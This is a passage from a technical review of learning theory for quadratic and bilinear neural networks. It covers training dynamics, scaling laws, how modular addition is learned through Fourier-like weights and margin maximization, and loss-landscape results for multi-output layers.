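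In one special case the student reaches exactly the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. Write the output on example i as tr(SAᵢ), where Aᵢ is a data matrix (for a quadratic network, xᵢxᵢᵀ), and suppose that all the Aᵢ share the same eigenvectors. Let aᵢₖ be the eigenvalue of Aᵢ along the k-th one. Gradient flow multiplies the k-th diagonal entry of S by an exponential, so after training it equals

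sₖ = ε^(1 − Σᵢ uᵢaᵢₖ)

for some numbers uᵢ that depend on the residuals along the way. As ε goes to zero, an entry can stay positive only if Σᵢ uᵢaᵢₖ tends to 1, and the entries that vanish have a sum of at most 1. These are the optimality conditions for minimizing Σₖ sₖ, the nuclear norm, among all fits. For a quadratic network the special case is very narrow, because xxᵀ and zzᵀ share eigenvectors only if x and z are parallel or perpendicular.

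### Gradient flow on a finite training set

The arguments so far cover unlimited data or weights close to zero. Martin and colleagues describe the whole trajectory for finite data. They take the same large-d limit as the error formula but allow the student any width proportional to d. They use dynamical mean-field theory, a method from statistical physics that replaces the individual examples with their average effect on the weights. Several steps of the derivation are not rigorous, so they check the results against gradient descent, mostly at d = 100.

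Their equations add a random matrix and a memory term to the flow for unlimited data. The random matrix is added to T, and its variance at time t is proportional to (2e(t) + Δ)/(4α), where e(t) is the current test error, Δ the label noise and α = n/d². This is the formula for δ² from the error theorem, with the current error in place of the final one, so this variance falls as the student learns. The memory term arises because training reuses the same examples, which makes the residuals depend on what the student has already fitted.

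To find where training with weight decay ends, Martin and colleagues assume that the memory fades and the noise settles. The remaining equation, known as the Oja flow, has an exact solution. It has the same form as the flow derived above, with T replaced by the noisy copy T + δZ and every eigenvalue lowered by a fixed amount q. From almost every initialization, a student with m neurons ends with the m largest positive eigenvalues of T + δZ − qI. For m ≥ d, the result is the soft-thresholded matrix that Erba and colleagues derived from the global minimum. The two derivations are independent, so their agreement makes it more credible that gradient descent reaches the minimum that Erba and colleagues describe.

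The flow approaches this limit slowly. Averaged over all directions, the squared distance to the final matrix falls like t⁻³ if the student is wider than the rank of the unrestricted solution, and like t⁻¹ if it is narrower. A rough count explains both exponents. At time t, the flow has not yet settled the directions whose eigenvalues lie within about 1/t of the cutoff, which are a fraction of about 1/t of all directions. In a wide student the cutoff is at zero, so each of these directions has a squared error of about t⁻², and the total is about t⁻³. In a narrow student the cutoff lies between the m-th eigenvalue and the next one. Both are sizeable, so choosing the wrong one gives an error that does not shrink with t, and the total is about t⁻¹.

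The assumption that memory fades is less well supported for narrow students, where the analysis gives a few unstable directions, with an average sensitivity that grows like log d. The simulations still agree with the predictions.

A student's width also changes how many examples it needs. With d = 300, a noiseless teacher with 60 neurons and vanishing weight decay, a student with 60 neurons needs 16,200 examples to recover the teacher, the same number as the best possible method. The number needed rises with the student's width to about 23,000 at roughly 130 neurons, then stays constant. A student as wide as the teacher needs fewer examples because it has no spare neurons to fit wrong directions, but choosing this width requires knowing the teacher's rank.

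Without weight decay, the result depends on the size of the starting weights. In runs with d = 100 and a teacher of 50 neurons, the error curves for different starting sizes differ widely below the interpolation threshold. Above it, they coincide and match the prediction for vanishing weight decay. Martin and colleagues conjecture that a wide student without weight decay recovers the teacher exactly only once the number of examples reaches the interpolation threshold, which is 30,600 in the case above. This is consistent with the theorem of Li, Ma and Zhang, which guarantees approximate recovery that improves as the starting weights shrink. If their size is fixed, the starting weights still affect the result until the data determine S completely.

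With noisy labels, the order of learning also makes the test error rise again late in training. Fitting the teacher's directions alone never brings the residuals to zero, so the weak directions keep growing until the student has fitted noise. Martin and colleagues observe this in their simulations even with some weight decay, though stronger weight decay reduces it. Stopping early would leave the weakest directions unlearned, but learning and overfitting happen on the same timescale here, so there is no long interval in which to stop safely. Montanari and Urbani found such an interval in a different model, whose activation also has a linear part.

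### From steps to power laws in training time

A teacher with two eigenvalues produces two steps, but a teacher with thousands of them produces a smooth curve. Suppose the eigenvalues fall like i^(−γ) with γ > ½. The student learns the i-th direction at a time proportional to i^γ·ln(1/ε). With time measured in units of ln(1/ε), it has learned about t^(1/γ) directions by time t. The remaining error is the sum of i^(−2γ) over the directions it has not learned, so

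error ∝ t^(−(2γ−1)/γ)

For γ = 1.25, the error falls as t^(−1.2). A student with m neurons can learn only m directions, so its error stops falling at a level proportional to m^(1−2γ).

Real training uses random batches of finite size, which this calculation ignores. In *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions*, Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues (2025) analyse stochastic gradient descent on a centred quadratic teacher with Gaussian inputs. The teacher has r perpendicular directions, where r grows like d^β for some β below 1, and its output weights are nonnegative and fall as a power law. They prove convergence and derive how the error falls with training time, sample size and the student's width, both for unlimited data and for online training, in which every step uses new examples. Their proof centres on a matrix Riccati equation, the same type as the equation for dS/dt above.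 Because online training has no fixed training set to memorize, such results do not describe interpolation or the gap between training and test error, as Girardin and colleagues point out.

### Power laws in the number of examples

For a fixed training set, Defilippis and colleagues derive the error of the trained network rather than the path towards it. Their teacher has eigenvalues √d·i^(−γ), the labels are noisy and the student has at least d neurons. Let N = n/d, and let λ̃ be the width-adjusted weight decay from the error formula. With N much smaller than 1 or much smaller than λ̃√d, the student learns nothing and the error stays constant. Otherwise the error follows one of these laws, up to constant factors:

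| Weight decay | Examples | Error | Eigenvalues of the trained matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ̃ ≪ √(N/d) | 1 ≪ N ≪ d^(4γ/(14γ−5)) | N^(−1+1/(2γ)) | outliers above a bulk of fitted noise |
| λ̃ ≪ √(N/d) | from there to N ≪ d | (N/d)^(2/5) | the same, but the bulk dominates the error |
| λ̃ ≪ 1 | N ≈ d | λ̃^(−2/3) | a very wide bulk |
| λ̃ ≪ √(N/d) | N ≫ d | d/N | a shrinking bulk and more outliers; a power-law tail once N ≫ d^(2γ) |
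| λ̃ ≫ √(N/d) | λ̃√d ≪ N ≪ λ̃d^(γ+1/2) | (λ̃√d/N)^(2−1/γ) | outliers only |
| λ̃ ≫ √(N/d) | N ≫ λ̃d^(γ+1/2) | (λ̃d/N)² | the teacher's spectrum, shifted down |

The first exponent comes from counting the learnable directions. The noise level δ is about √(Δd/(4N)), and the i-th teacher direction stands out from the noise if √d·i^(−γ) > δ, which holds for roughly the first (4N/Δ)^(1/(2γ)) directions. The squared eigenvalues of the rest sum to order N^(−1+1/(2γ)). For γ = 1.25, the error falls like N^(−0.6) until N reaches about d^0.4. Beyond that, fitting noise adds more error than learning new directions removes, so the error rises with more data until N ≈ d.

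With strong weight decay the same count applies, but the cutoff is the shift λ̃d²/(4n) that weight decay subtracts from every eigenvalue, so the exponent changes. At λ̃ ≈ √(N/d), the boundary between the two halves of the table, this shift is just large enough to remove the noise bulk. This value of λ̃ is also the best choice, up to logarithmic factors, wherever the bulk would increase the error. It achieves the best possible rate, which is N^(−1+1/(2γ)) up to N ≈ d^(2γ) and d/N from there on.

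Large trained networks with heavy-tailed weight spectra tend to generalize better, and Defilippis and colleagues offer their result, the power-law tail in the fourth row, as an explanation. In this model, the tail appears when the student has enough data to reproduce the teacher's whole spectrum. This requires n ≫ d^(2γ+1), which is far more than ten million examples for d = 100 and γ = 1.25. But the student has a tail because the teacher has one. If the teacher has 60 equal eigenvalues, a student that generalizes perfectly has no tail.

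### What a limited width adds

Girardin and colleagues extend the diagram to students with m < d neurons. With weak weight decay and N ≪ d, the error changes direction up to twice as the width grows:

- For m ≪ N^(1/(2γ)) it falls like m^(1−2γ), because each new neuron captures another teacher direction.
- For N^(1/(2γ)) ≪ m ≪ N it rises like m/N, because the extra neurons fit noise.
- For m ≫ N it falls again like N/m and then reaches the value for a full-width student, which no longer depends on m.

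The error peaks at m ≈ N, where the number of weights, md, equals the number of examples. If we ignore constant factors, then with d = 400, 3,200 examples and γ = 1.25, the error falls until the student has two or three neurons, rises until it has about eight, and levels off at about 28 neurons.

The best width, N^(1/(2γ)), equals the number of teacher directions that stand out from the noise, and it is also the best number of eigenvalues to keep after training at full width. For small N, the error has the same exponent at the dip and on the plateau at large width, so the constants determine which is lower. In experiments at d = 400 with γ = 0.6, the best width jumped from the dip to the start of the plateau as the label noise decreased. Strong weight decay removes the rise in error. The error then falls like m^(1−2γ) until m reaches the number of outliers that weight decay leaves, after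 which adding neurons makes no difference.

Like the spectra in the previous section, most of these exponents rest on simulations with Gaussian inputs and on equations applied outside the range where they have been proved. Girardin and colleagues do not claim that the exponents hold for deep networks.

### Do other architectures reduce to a quadratic model?

Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Quadratic Forms*, claim that the step-like learning of quadratic networks occurs in many architectures, because most layers look quadratic when their weights are close to zero. Consider a layer made of interchangeable units, such as hidden neurons, attention heads or convolution channels, and let wᵢ be the list of all weights of unit i, including its output weights. Assume that the output is three times differentiable in the weights, that reordering the units leaves it unchanged, and that its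 gradient with respect to a unit vanishes whenever that unit's weights are all zero. Then for small weights

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + Σᵢ wᵢᵀA(x)wᵢ

where f₀(x) is the output at zero weights, A(x) is a symmetric matrix that depends on the input and the architecture, and the error is of third order in the weights. The proof is a Taylor expansion. The gradient condition removes the linear terms and all products of weights from different units, and the symmetry gives every unit the same matrix A(x).

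For a quadratic network with fixed output weights, A(x) = xxᵀ and the formula is exact. For other networks, the formula is quadratic in the weights but may not be quadratic in the input. For example, a tanh neuron computes v·tanh(uᵀx), which for small weights is about v·uᵀx. This is quadratic in (u, v) but linear in x. A tanh network with one hidden layer is therefore approximately a linear model with two layers of weights when its weights are near zero, and it has no interaction matrix in the sense of the earlier sections.

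In this quadratic model, training depends on the weights only through the matrix S = Σᵢ wᵢwᵢᵀ. One gradient step changes W to W(I − ηH), where η is the step size and H depends only on the data and S, so S becomes (I − ηH)S(I − ηH). Two quadratic networks that start with the same S and train on the same batches therefore compute the same function after every step. With 300 inputs, 300 neurons can produce any starting S, so a network with 30,000 neurons trains exactly like some network with 300. Ziyin and colleagues prove a general version that also holds with weight decay and momentum, but not with Adam.

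They solve the equation for M in several cases and obtain the logistic curves described above. When the growth rates and target strengths fall as power laws, the steps merge into a power law in training time. For a quadratic teacher, their exponent reduces to (2γ−1)/γ. One of their cases assumes that the data are spread evenly over all symmetric matrices. Unlimited centred Gaussian data have this property, so this case covers the two-eigenvalue example. Most of the other cases require all the matrices A(x) to share eigenvectors. The scaling result assumes the power-law spectrum, as they state. They tested it mainly on a tanh network with Fourier features whose strengths they chose to follow power laws. Its loss fell roughly as predicted, but the loss of an ordinary tanh network on the raw input did not follow a power law.

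### How far the expansion reaches into training

The approximation holds near zero weights, but training ends with weights large enough to fit the labels. To test how well it holds during training, Ziyin and colleagues trained a tanh-type network, a convolutional layer and two kinds of attention layer alongside their quadratic approximations, using gradient descent, momentum and Adam. When the starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.01, the models and their approximations agreed almost exactly until the end of training. At 0.2, they visibly diverged.

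This test is favourable to the approximation, because a low-rank model of the same quadratic form generated the labels. The networks never had to learn anything the approximation could not represent. Width also makes the approximation more accurate. Suppose a tanh network with one input has to learn f(x) = x. A single neuron with u = v = 1 outputs 0.76 at x = 1, where the quadratic model gives 1. If there are 100 neurons, each with u = v = 0.1, the output is 0.997, because each neuron's weights are still small at the end of training and the expansion is still accurate.

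For a target outside the quadratic model, the expansion can fail from the start. If the same tanh network is trained on x² − 1 with Gaussian inputs, the approximation is linear in x and therefore uncorrelated with the labels, so it predicts that the network never learns anything. A network with bias terms can learn this target, but only through terms the approximation leaves out. Ziyin and colleagues report plateaus in their experiments that the quadratic model does not explain, and attribute them to terms of third and higher order. They also exclude ReLU, which is not differentiable at zero, and say that bias terms and normalization layers need separate treatment.

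The same problem affects bilinear layers. With D fixed, a bilinear unit is exactly quadratic in its weights. If D is trained too, the unit computes v(lᵀx)(rᵀx), a product of three weights, so A(x) is zero and the theorem gives no information about training. The growth near zero is then of a different kind. Let l and r both point along a teacher eigenvector with eigenvalue τ, and let l, r and v all have size a. In the time units used above, gradient flow gives

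da/dt = ½τa²

and a reaches full size after a time of about 2/(τa). For τ = 2 and a = 0.01 that is about 100, compared with 2.5 for a quadratic neuron with weights of the same size. At a = 0.001 the times are about 1,000 and 3.6. The starting size now matters as much as the strength of the direction. A unit along a direction with τ = 1 that starts at 0.03 finishes before one along a direction with τ = 2 that starts at 0.01. This calculation follows one unit at a time, and in a wide layer many units compete for each direction. But it shows that the rule "strongest first" depends on fixed output weights. Training the output weights brings back a dependence on the random start that falls away only if all units start at nearly the same size.

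## Modular addition learned by a quadratic network

For one task, addition modulo a prime p, the theory of quadratic networks predicts the weights themselves, and interpretability researchers have found the same structure in trained models. Given two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1, the network must output the remainder of a + b after division by p. When p = 5, the output for 2 and 4 is 1.

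The network receives a as a list of p numbers, all zero except for a 1 at position a, and b as a second list of the same kind. It has 2p inputs and p outputs, one score for each possible answer c, and it predicts the answer with the highest score. Each neuron sums one weight for a and one for b, squares the sum, and multiplies the result by a weight for each answer, so it contributes (u(a) + v(b))²·w(c) to the score of c. There are only p² possible pairs (a, b), which is 12,769 for p = 113.

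In 2022, Power and colleagues trained small transformers on part of such tables. The models soon fitted every training example but failed on the rest, and their test accuracy jumped only much later. This delayed generalization is called grokking. Nanda and colleagues then analyzed a one-layer transformer that had learned modular addition and found that it turned numbers into angles and added the angles. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, produced the same delayed jump in a quadratic network with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, training on 49% of the pairs for p = 97. He also wrote down weights that solve the task.

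### How a square adds two angles

Give each number x the angle ωx, where ω = 2πk/p and the frequency k is a whole number from 1 to (p − 1)/2. Let one neuron have the weights

u(a) = cos(ωa + α), v(b) = cos(ωb + β), w(c) = cos(ωc + γ)

where α, β and γ are constant shifts, called phases. Squaring u(a) + v(b) produces u(a)², v(b)² and the product 2u(a)v(b). By a school identity,

2u(a)v(b) = cos(ω(a + b) + α + β) + cos(ω(a − b) + α − β)

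The first term depends on a and b only through their sum. Multiplying it by w(c) gives

½cos(ω(a + b − c) + α + β − γ) + ½cos(ω(a + b + c) + α + β + γ)

If γ = α + β, the phases drop out of the first of these terms, leaving ½cos(ω(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the right answer. The neuron's other terms all keep some combination of phases, such as α − β or 2α + 2β. Across many neurons with different phases, these terms cancel and the useful term adds up.

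Gromov draws α and β at random, so the cancellation is approximate and improves with width. His trained networks learn nearly the same solution, with α + β − γ clustered around zero, more tightly with AdamW than with gradient descent. They reach perfect test accuracy at a smaller width than networks built from his formula, because training can adjust the phases so that they cancel better than random phases.

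### The weights for one frequency

Eight neurons with well-chosen phases cancel the unwanted terms exactly. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023), Morwani, Edelman and colleagues arrange them in four pairs. In the table, the upper signs belong to the first neuron of a pair and the lower signs to the second.

| Pair | Weight for a | Weight for b | Weight for answer c |
|---|---|---|---|
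| 1 | cos ωa | ±cos ωb | ±cos ωc |
| 2 | sin ωa | ±sin ωb | ∓cos ωc |
| 3 | sin ωa | ±cos ωb | ±sin ωc |
| 4 | cos ωa | ±sin ωb | ±sin ωc |

Each pair is a difference of two squares, which equals four times a product. The four pairs add up to 4cos(ω(a + b − c)).

Take p = 5, k = 1, a = 2 and b = 4, so that ω is 72°. In the first pair, the weights for a and b are −0.809 and 0.309. The two neurons square their sum and difference, giving (−0.500)² = 0.25 and (−1.118)² = 1.25, so the pair contributes −1.00·cos(72°c). The other pairs contribute 2.24·cos(72°c), 0.73·sin(72°c) and 3.08·sin(72°c). At c = 1 the four contributions add up to 4.00. Adding the eight neurons needed for the frequency k = 2 gives the following scores.

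| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 1.24 | 4.00 | 1.24 | −3.24 | −3.24 |
| Frequency 2 | −3.24 | 4.00 | −3.24 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Sum | −2.00 | 8.00 | −2.00 | −2.00 | −2.00 |

One frequency is enough to rank the right answer first, but the margin is very small when p is large. For p = 113 and k = 1, the right answer scores 4 and its neighbours score 3.994. With all 56 frequencies, the right answer scores 224 and every other answer scores −2.

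A bilinear layer needs only four hidden units per frequency, since each unit computes a single product. One row of L reads a, the matching row of R reads b, and the corresponding column of D holds the weights for c.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, study networks that use the same weights for a and b. Then α = β, so terms with the phase α − β no longer cancel. This leaves false peaks at the answers 2a and 2b, but they are half as high as the true one, and the network still answers correctly. They also trained a ReLU network with 512 neurons for p = 23 and, after training, replaced ReLU with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the square and fell to 3.6% with the cube. For this task, the quadratic analysis describes a good part of what a ReLU network learns.

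### Why the network doesn't simply memorize the table

A network can compute every sum modulo p correctly without sinusoidal weights. Morwani and colleagues give an example with two neurons for each input pair (a, b). The two neurons' squares cancel on every other input, so together they store one entry of the addition table. For p = 113 this takes 25,538 neurons.

The complete data set doesn't determine the interaction matrices either. With p = 113, the matrix for each answer c has 226 rows and 25,651 free entries, but the 12,769 possible inputs give only 12,769 equations. Some entries, such as the one that multiplies "a = 3" by "a = 7", don't affect the output on any valid input.

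Morwani and colleagues explain the preference for waves by the size of the weights. A network's margin is the smallest gap, over all training examples, between the score of the right answer and the highest wrong score. Larger weights produce larger gaps, so they compare networks of equal norm. Their norm, L₂,₃, collects all 3p weights of a neuron into one vector, cubes its length, adds up the cubes over all neurons and takes the cube root. They prove that if the data contain all p² pairs and the width is at least 4(p − 1), every network with the largest possible margin has two properties:

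- Each neuron carries a single frequency. Its weights are cosines of equal amplitude with γ = α + β.
- Every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 occurs in at least one neuron.

The largest margin is √(2/27)/(√p·(p − 1)). The eight-neuron construction reaches it, because its gap is 2p and the cubes of its neuron lengths sum to 4(p − 1)(3p/2)^(3/2). The paper's appendix gives wrong answers a score of 0, but the correct score in its units is −½, and only this value agrees with the margin in the theorem. The memorizing network, with optimally scaled weights, has a margin of 2/(3√3·p²), which for p = 113 is 7.6 times smaller than the largest margin.

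The proof first replaces the smallest gap with an average over all inputs and wrong answers, which can be maximized one neuron at a time. For one neuron, this average depends only on the amplitudes and phases of its waves. Each frequency contributes the product of its amplitudes in u, v and w, multiplied by the cosine of α + β − γ. The norm limits the sum of the squared amplitudes. Splitting that sum equally between two frequencies gives 2·(½)^(3/2) = 0.71 times the average from one frequency, so the best neuron uses only one.

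The smallest gap cannot exceed the average gap, so the largest average gap any network can achieve is an upper limit on the margin. The eight-neuron construction reaches this limit because its gap is the same for every input and every wrong answer. Any other network that reaches it must also have equal gaps everywhere. A table of scores with equal gaps contains every frequency, and each neuron supplies only one, so the network must have neurons for every frequency.

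The L₂,₃ norm uses the cube of each neuron's weight norm, and a neuron's output is also cubic in its weights, so splitting a neuron into two copies with half the output each leaves the norm unchanged. For the same reason, a cubic penalty restored the nuclear norm for networks with trained output weights. Ordinary weight decay adds up squares instead, so the penalty is 26% larger for the two copies, which favours fewer neurons. The theorem therefore does not show that a network trained with ordinary weight decay will use every frequency.

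The theorem also doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find the maximum-margin solution, and the landscape theorems for one output and fixed output weights don't guarantee this either. Morwani and colleagues rely on a 2019 result of Wei and colleagues that, as the penalty on the weights shrinks to zero, the global minimum of the cross-entropy loss (the usual loss for classification) reaches the largest margin. They trained 500 quadratic neurons for p = 71, where the theorem requires 280, with a small L₂,₃ penalty. The margin approached the predicted maximum, and almost every neuron had a single frequency. In a ReLU network with ordinary weight decay, the strongest frequency accounted for about 90% of a typical neuron's power.

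### How a neuron ends up with its frequency

At the start of training, a neuron's random weights contain every frequency. He et al. show that when the weights are small, each frequency in each neuron develops independently of the others. Its amplitude grows at a rate proportional to the cosine of the phase mismatch (α + β − γ in the notation above), while training turns the mismatch toward zero. The frequency that starts with a large amplitude and a small mismatch outgrows the others, until the neuron has that frequency alone.

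Once the phases match and the three amplitudes are equal, the common amplitude s obeys

ds/dt = Cs² − λs

where λ is the strength of weight decay and C is the same for all frequencies. Without weight decay, this is the growth law of a bilinear unit with trained output weights. That law made the starting size matter as much as the strength of a direction. Here all directions are equally strong, so only the start matters. With C = 1 and λ = 0, suppose that two frequencies in a neuron start at 0.012 and 0.010. When the first reaches 1, the second is at 0.057, so a lead of 20% has become a factor of 18.

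With weight decay λ, amplitudes below λ/C shrink instead of growing. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) derives this threshold and compares four strengths of weight decay in networks with a smooth activation, GELU, trained on 80% of the pairs with 10% of the training labels replaced by random ones. Without weight decay, the network memorized all the training labels, including the random ones, and scored zero on the test pairs. At λ = 0.0001, it memorized the random labels but still generalized. At 0.0005, it generalized without fitting the random labels, and at 0.001 it failed to learn. Gromov's networks generalized without weight decay, so the need for it depends on the set-up.

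He and colleagues decompose the weights into waves because earlier work had found waves, whereas Wang and colleagues derive the waves from the training data. For a fixed a, the table that links each b to its answer is a cyclic shift by a positions. Shifting by 2 and then by 3 is the same as shifting by 3 and then by 2, so the shift matrices commute and share a set of eigenvectors. These eigenvectors are the waves, and they can be computed before training. Wang and colleagues applied the same method to the XOR operation and report that the trained network showed the predicted frequency. Their derivation assumes small weights and a complete table with correct labels, and they bound the deviation for a random sample of the table.

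In the Fourier basis, the table of correct answers becomes a three-dimensional array whose only nonzero entries lie on a diagonal. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) studies gradient flow on arrays of this kind, with modular addition as its main motivation.

### A bilinear layer before and after the jump

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a single bilinear layer with 64 hidden units on modular addition for p = 113, using 60% of the pairs and 100,000 steps of AdamW with a weight decay of 0.06. They compared checkpoints from different times in training by tensor similarity, the weight-based score that equals 1 when two models compute the same function up to a positive factor.

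The layer fitted its training examples almost immediately, and its accuracy on the remaining pairs later jumped from chance to perfect. The similarity scores fall into three blocks, which correspond to the initial network, the memorizing network and the final one. The network's frequencies kept changing after the jump and settled only near the end of training, at about the time the loss reached its lowest value. When test accuracy first reached 100%, the mixture of frequencies was therefore different from the final one.

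This is one run on one task, but other networks behaved similarly. Gromov found that each neuron's weights kept concentrating quickly on a few frequencies after test accuracy had reached 100%. He et al. trained on 75% of the pairs with strong weight decay and describe three stages. The network first memorizes the training data. Weight decay then removes the losing frequencies, and the test loss drops sharply. In a long final stage, weight decay slowly cleans up what remains.

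The margin theorem does not cover the bilinear layer of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, because the layer was trained on only part of the addition table, used ordinary weight decay, and was too narrow. Its 64 units amount to 128 quadratic neurons, but the theorem requires 448. At four units per frequency, the layer has room for only 16 of the 56 frequencies, and the theorem does not predict which ones it keeps.

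Some of the late change may also have had no effect on the answers. Tensor similarity compares functions on all possible inputs, including those that do not encode a pair (a, b), so it registers changes in interaction entries that no valid input uses. The falling loss shows that at least part of the change did affect the answers. The score alone does not show what the network was changing into, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues plotted the frequencies of the weights. They knew to look for frequencies because Nanda and colleagues had already worked out the circuit.

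### What the prediction depended on

The prediction starts from a known symmetry, which is that adding 1 to a and subtracting 1 from b leaves the answer unchanged. The same waves can therefore be used for all p answers. Morwani and colleagues extend their theorem to some other operations with a known symmetry, such as combining permutations of up to five objects. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) gives a formula for sums of more than two numbers, and a trained network learned similar periodic weights for sums of four numbers modulo 11.

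Small changes to the task can remove the symmetry. Gromov's weights still work for a² + b² modulo p, because one can square each number before turning it into an angle. For (a + b)² his formula is right only about half the time, since most squares have two square roots. For a² + b² + ab he has no formula, and his network had to train on more than 95% of the table to reach perfect accuracy. For a³ + ab² + b its test accuracy never rose above 1%, even when it trained on 90% of the table. He knows of no way to predict which functions a given architecture will generalize on.

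The proof also uses the full table, with every pair equally common, because otherwise the averages over a and b would not remove all mixed frequencies exactly. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) covers training on n of the p² pairs. It bounds the test error by the share of training examples with a small margin plus a term proportional to √(p/n), up to logarithmic factors. The second term grows with the network's width and shrinks as the margin grows relative to the weights. The bound does not identify the circuit.

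Morwani and colleagues chose a norm that fits a network whose output is cubic in its weights. Their proof doesn't cover ordinary weight decay, but their ReLU experiment suggests that each neuron still learns a single frequency under it, at least approximately.

Natural tasks rarely meet any of these conditions. Language contains some modular addition, in weekdays, months and clock times. But some combinations appear far more often than others in a language model's training data, and the model learns them with neurons that also serve many other purposes. Wang and colleagues' approach looks easiest to apply to natural tasks, because it starts from statistics that anyone can compute from a training set. It still requires the matrices built from those statistics to share eigenvectors, as the cyclic shifts do, and matrices from an arbitrary data set generally do not.

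## A bilinear layer with many outputs: from one matrix to a tensor

The training theorems discussed so far mostly concern networks with one output. An MLP layer in a transformer usually has as many outputs as inputs, and all of them read the same hidden units. With h hidden units and k outputs, a bilinear layer computes

f_c(x) = Σⱼ D_cj (lⱼᵀx)(rⱼᵀx) = xᵀS_c x

S_c = Σⱼ D_cj · ½(lⱼrⱼᵀ + rⱼlⱼᵀ)

where lⱼ and rⱼ are the rows of L and R for hidden unit j, and c runs from 1 to k. Each output has its own interaction matrix, but all k matrices are mixtures of the same h products. Stacked on top of each other, they form a third-order tensor T, whose entry T_cab is the entry of S_c in row a and column b. For 512 inputs and 512 outputs, T has 67 million independent entries. A layer with 2,048 hidden units specifies them with about 3 million weights.

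For any direction u in the output space, the matrix Σ_c u_c S_c gives the output along u exactly, and its eigendecomposition works as it does for a single output. But one list of eigenvectors no longer describes the whole layer, because two symmetric matrices share a full set of eigenvectors only if they commute. Decomposing all 512 outputs separately gives 262,144 eigenvectors, 128 times the number of hidden units.

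The smallest number of quadratic neurons that produces all the outputs is a kind of rank for the tensor, and it can exceed the rank of every matrix in the tensor. For example, let f₁ = x₁² − x₂² and f₂ = 2x₁x₂, the real and imaginary parts of (x₁ + ix₂)². A bilinear layer computes both with two units, (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) and 2x₁x₂. A quadratic network needs three neurons, such as x₁², x₂² and (x₁ + x₂)², although each output's matrix has rank 2. If two neurons were enough, some combination af₁ + bf₂, with a and b not both zero, would cancel one of them and leave a multiple of a single square, whose matrix has rank at most 1. But the matrix of af₁ + bf₂ is [[a, b], [b, −a]], which has determinant −(a² + b²) and therefore rank 2.

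### How wide the layer has to be

A quadratic network with one output and trained output weights has no spurious valleys once it has as many neurons as inputs. *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes* proves the same for any number of outputs when the network has d(d+1)/2 neurons, where d is the number of inputs, for any data and any convex loss.

The proof constructs a path along which the loss never rises. If the squares computed by the neurons are linearly dependent, the output weights of one neuron can shrink to zero while those of the others change to keep the function the same. That neuron's input weights can then change direction without affecting the loss. Repeating this makes the neurons' squares span all quadratic forms, a space of dimension d(d+1)/2. Training only the output weights then reaches the global minimum, because that problem is convex. These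 steps work for any number of outputs, and also for bilinear units, whose products span the same space.

For d = 512 the bound is 131,328 hidden units, 64 times the 2,048 units in a language model that Pearce and colleagues trained with the same d. Kazemipour and colleagues add a separate trainable multiple of |x|² to each output. They show that gradient descent with small steps and a random start then reaches a global minimum with probability 1 if the quadratic network has at least kd neurons. This requires fewer neurons than the first bound only when k is less than about d/2.

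Counting weights gives a lower limit on how many units a layer needs just to represent every possible target, which neither condition shows. A hidden unit has 2d + k weights, but two are redundant because its three weight vectors can be rescaled against each other. So h units have at most h(2d + k − 2) degrees of freedom, and representing every target requires at least as many as the tensor has, k·d(d+1)/2. The table applies this limit to the language model and to a digit classifier described below.

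| | Digit classifier (300 inputs, 10 outputs) | Language-model layer (512 inputs, 512 outputs) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units in the trained layer | 300 | 2,048 |
| Fewest bilinear units that could represent every target | 743 | 43,834 |
| Width without spurious valleys (*Spurious Valleys*) | 45,150 | 131,328 |
| Width for gradient descent, in quadratic neurons (Kazemipour and colleagues) | 3,000 | 262,144 |

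Both trained layers are too narrow for any of these guarantees to apply. This doesn't mean their training got stuck, because the conditions are sufficient and may not be necessary.

### A trap with two outputs

Width d is not enough, however, once a network has two outputs. Take the targets f₁ = x₁² − x₂² and f₂ = 2x₁x₂ again, with the training inputs (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), so that (1, 0) occurs twice. The student has two quadratic neurons with weights (ε, 1) and (−ε, 1). Their squares differ by 4εx₁x₂, so output weights of ±1/(2ε) reproduce f₂ exactly. For f₁, the best these neurons can do is a multiple of x₂² + ε²x₁². The total squared error is then

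3 − (2ε² − 1)²/(4ε⁴ + 4ε² + 3)

At ε = 0.1 the loss is 2.68 and the output weights for f₂ are ±5. At ε = 0.01 the loss is 2.667 and the weights are ±50. As ε shrinks to zero, the two neurons become parallel, their output weights grow without limit, and the loss approaches 8/3 without reaching it. As ε increases from zero, the loss rises to 3 at ε = 0.71 and then falls toward 2.

Working out the best output weights for every pair of neurons shows that any path from the valley at 8/3 to the one at 2 must reach a loss of at least 3. Gradient flow never increases the loss, so it cannot leave the worse valley. The loss also has no minimum, since no finite weights reach 2. Arjevani and colleagues point out that valleys like these, whose lowest point is at infinity, can exist in a landscape without bad local minima. A third neuron brings the loss to zero, so the bound d(d+1)/2 = 3 is exact in this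 example. With one output, two neurons would be enough to rule out spurious valleys.

The example uses quadratic neurons, and two bilinear units fit its targets perfectly. Arjevani and colleagues give a more general argument for bilinear layers with one output, and it carries over to several. The functions that h units can compute include everything a single unit can compute, at any scale, and averages of those functions give every quadratic map. So if h units cannot even approximate some quadratic map, the set of functions they can approximate is not convex. It then contains two functions for which part of the line segment between them lies outside the set. A convex loss that is low only near this segment has two separate low regions within the set. For 512 inputs and outputs, every width below 43,834 has such a loss. The loss may have to be artificial, so the argument does not prove that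 squared error or cross-entropy produces separate valleys on real data.

Extra width removes spurious valleys but not spurious local minima, and the minimum with negative output weights and zero hidden weights persists in quadratic networks with several outputs. A bilinear layer with one output and at least d units has no spurious minima, because the residuals combine into a single matrix M that must be zero at every local minimum. With several outputs, there is one such matrix M_c per output, and the same argument constrains only the sums Σ_c D_cj M_c, one for each hidden unit j. The matrices M_c can cancel in these sums without being zero, so the proof fails and leaves open whether wide bilinear layers with many outputs have spurious local minima.

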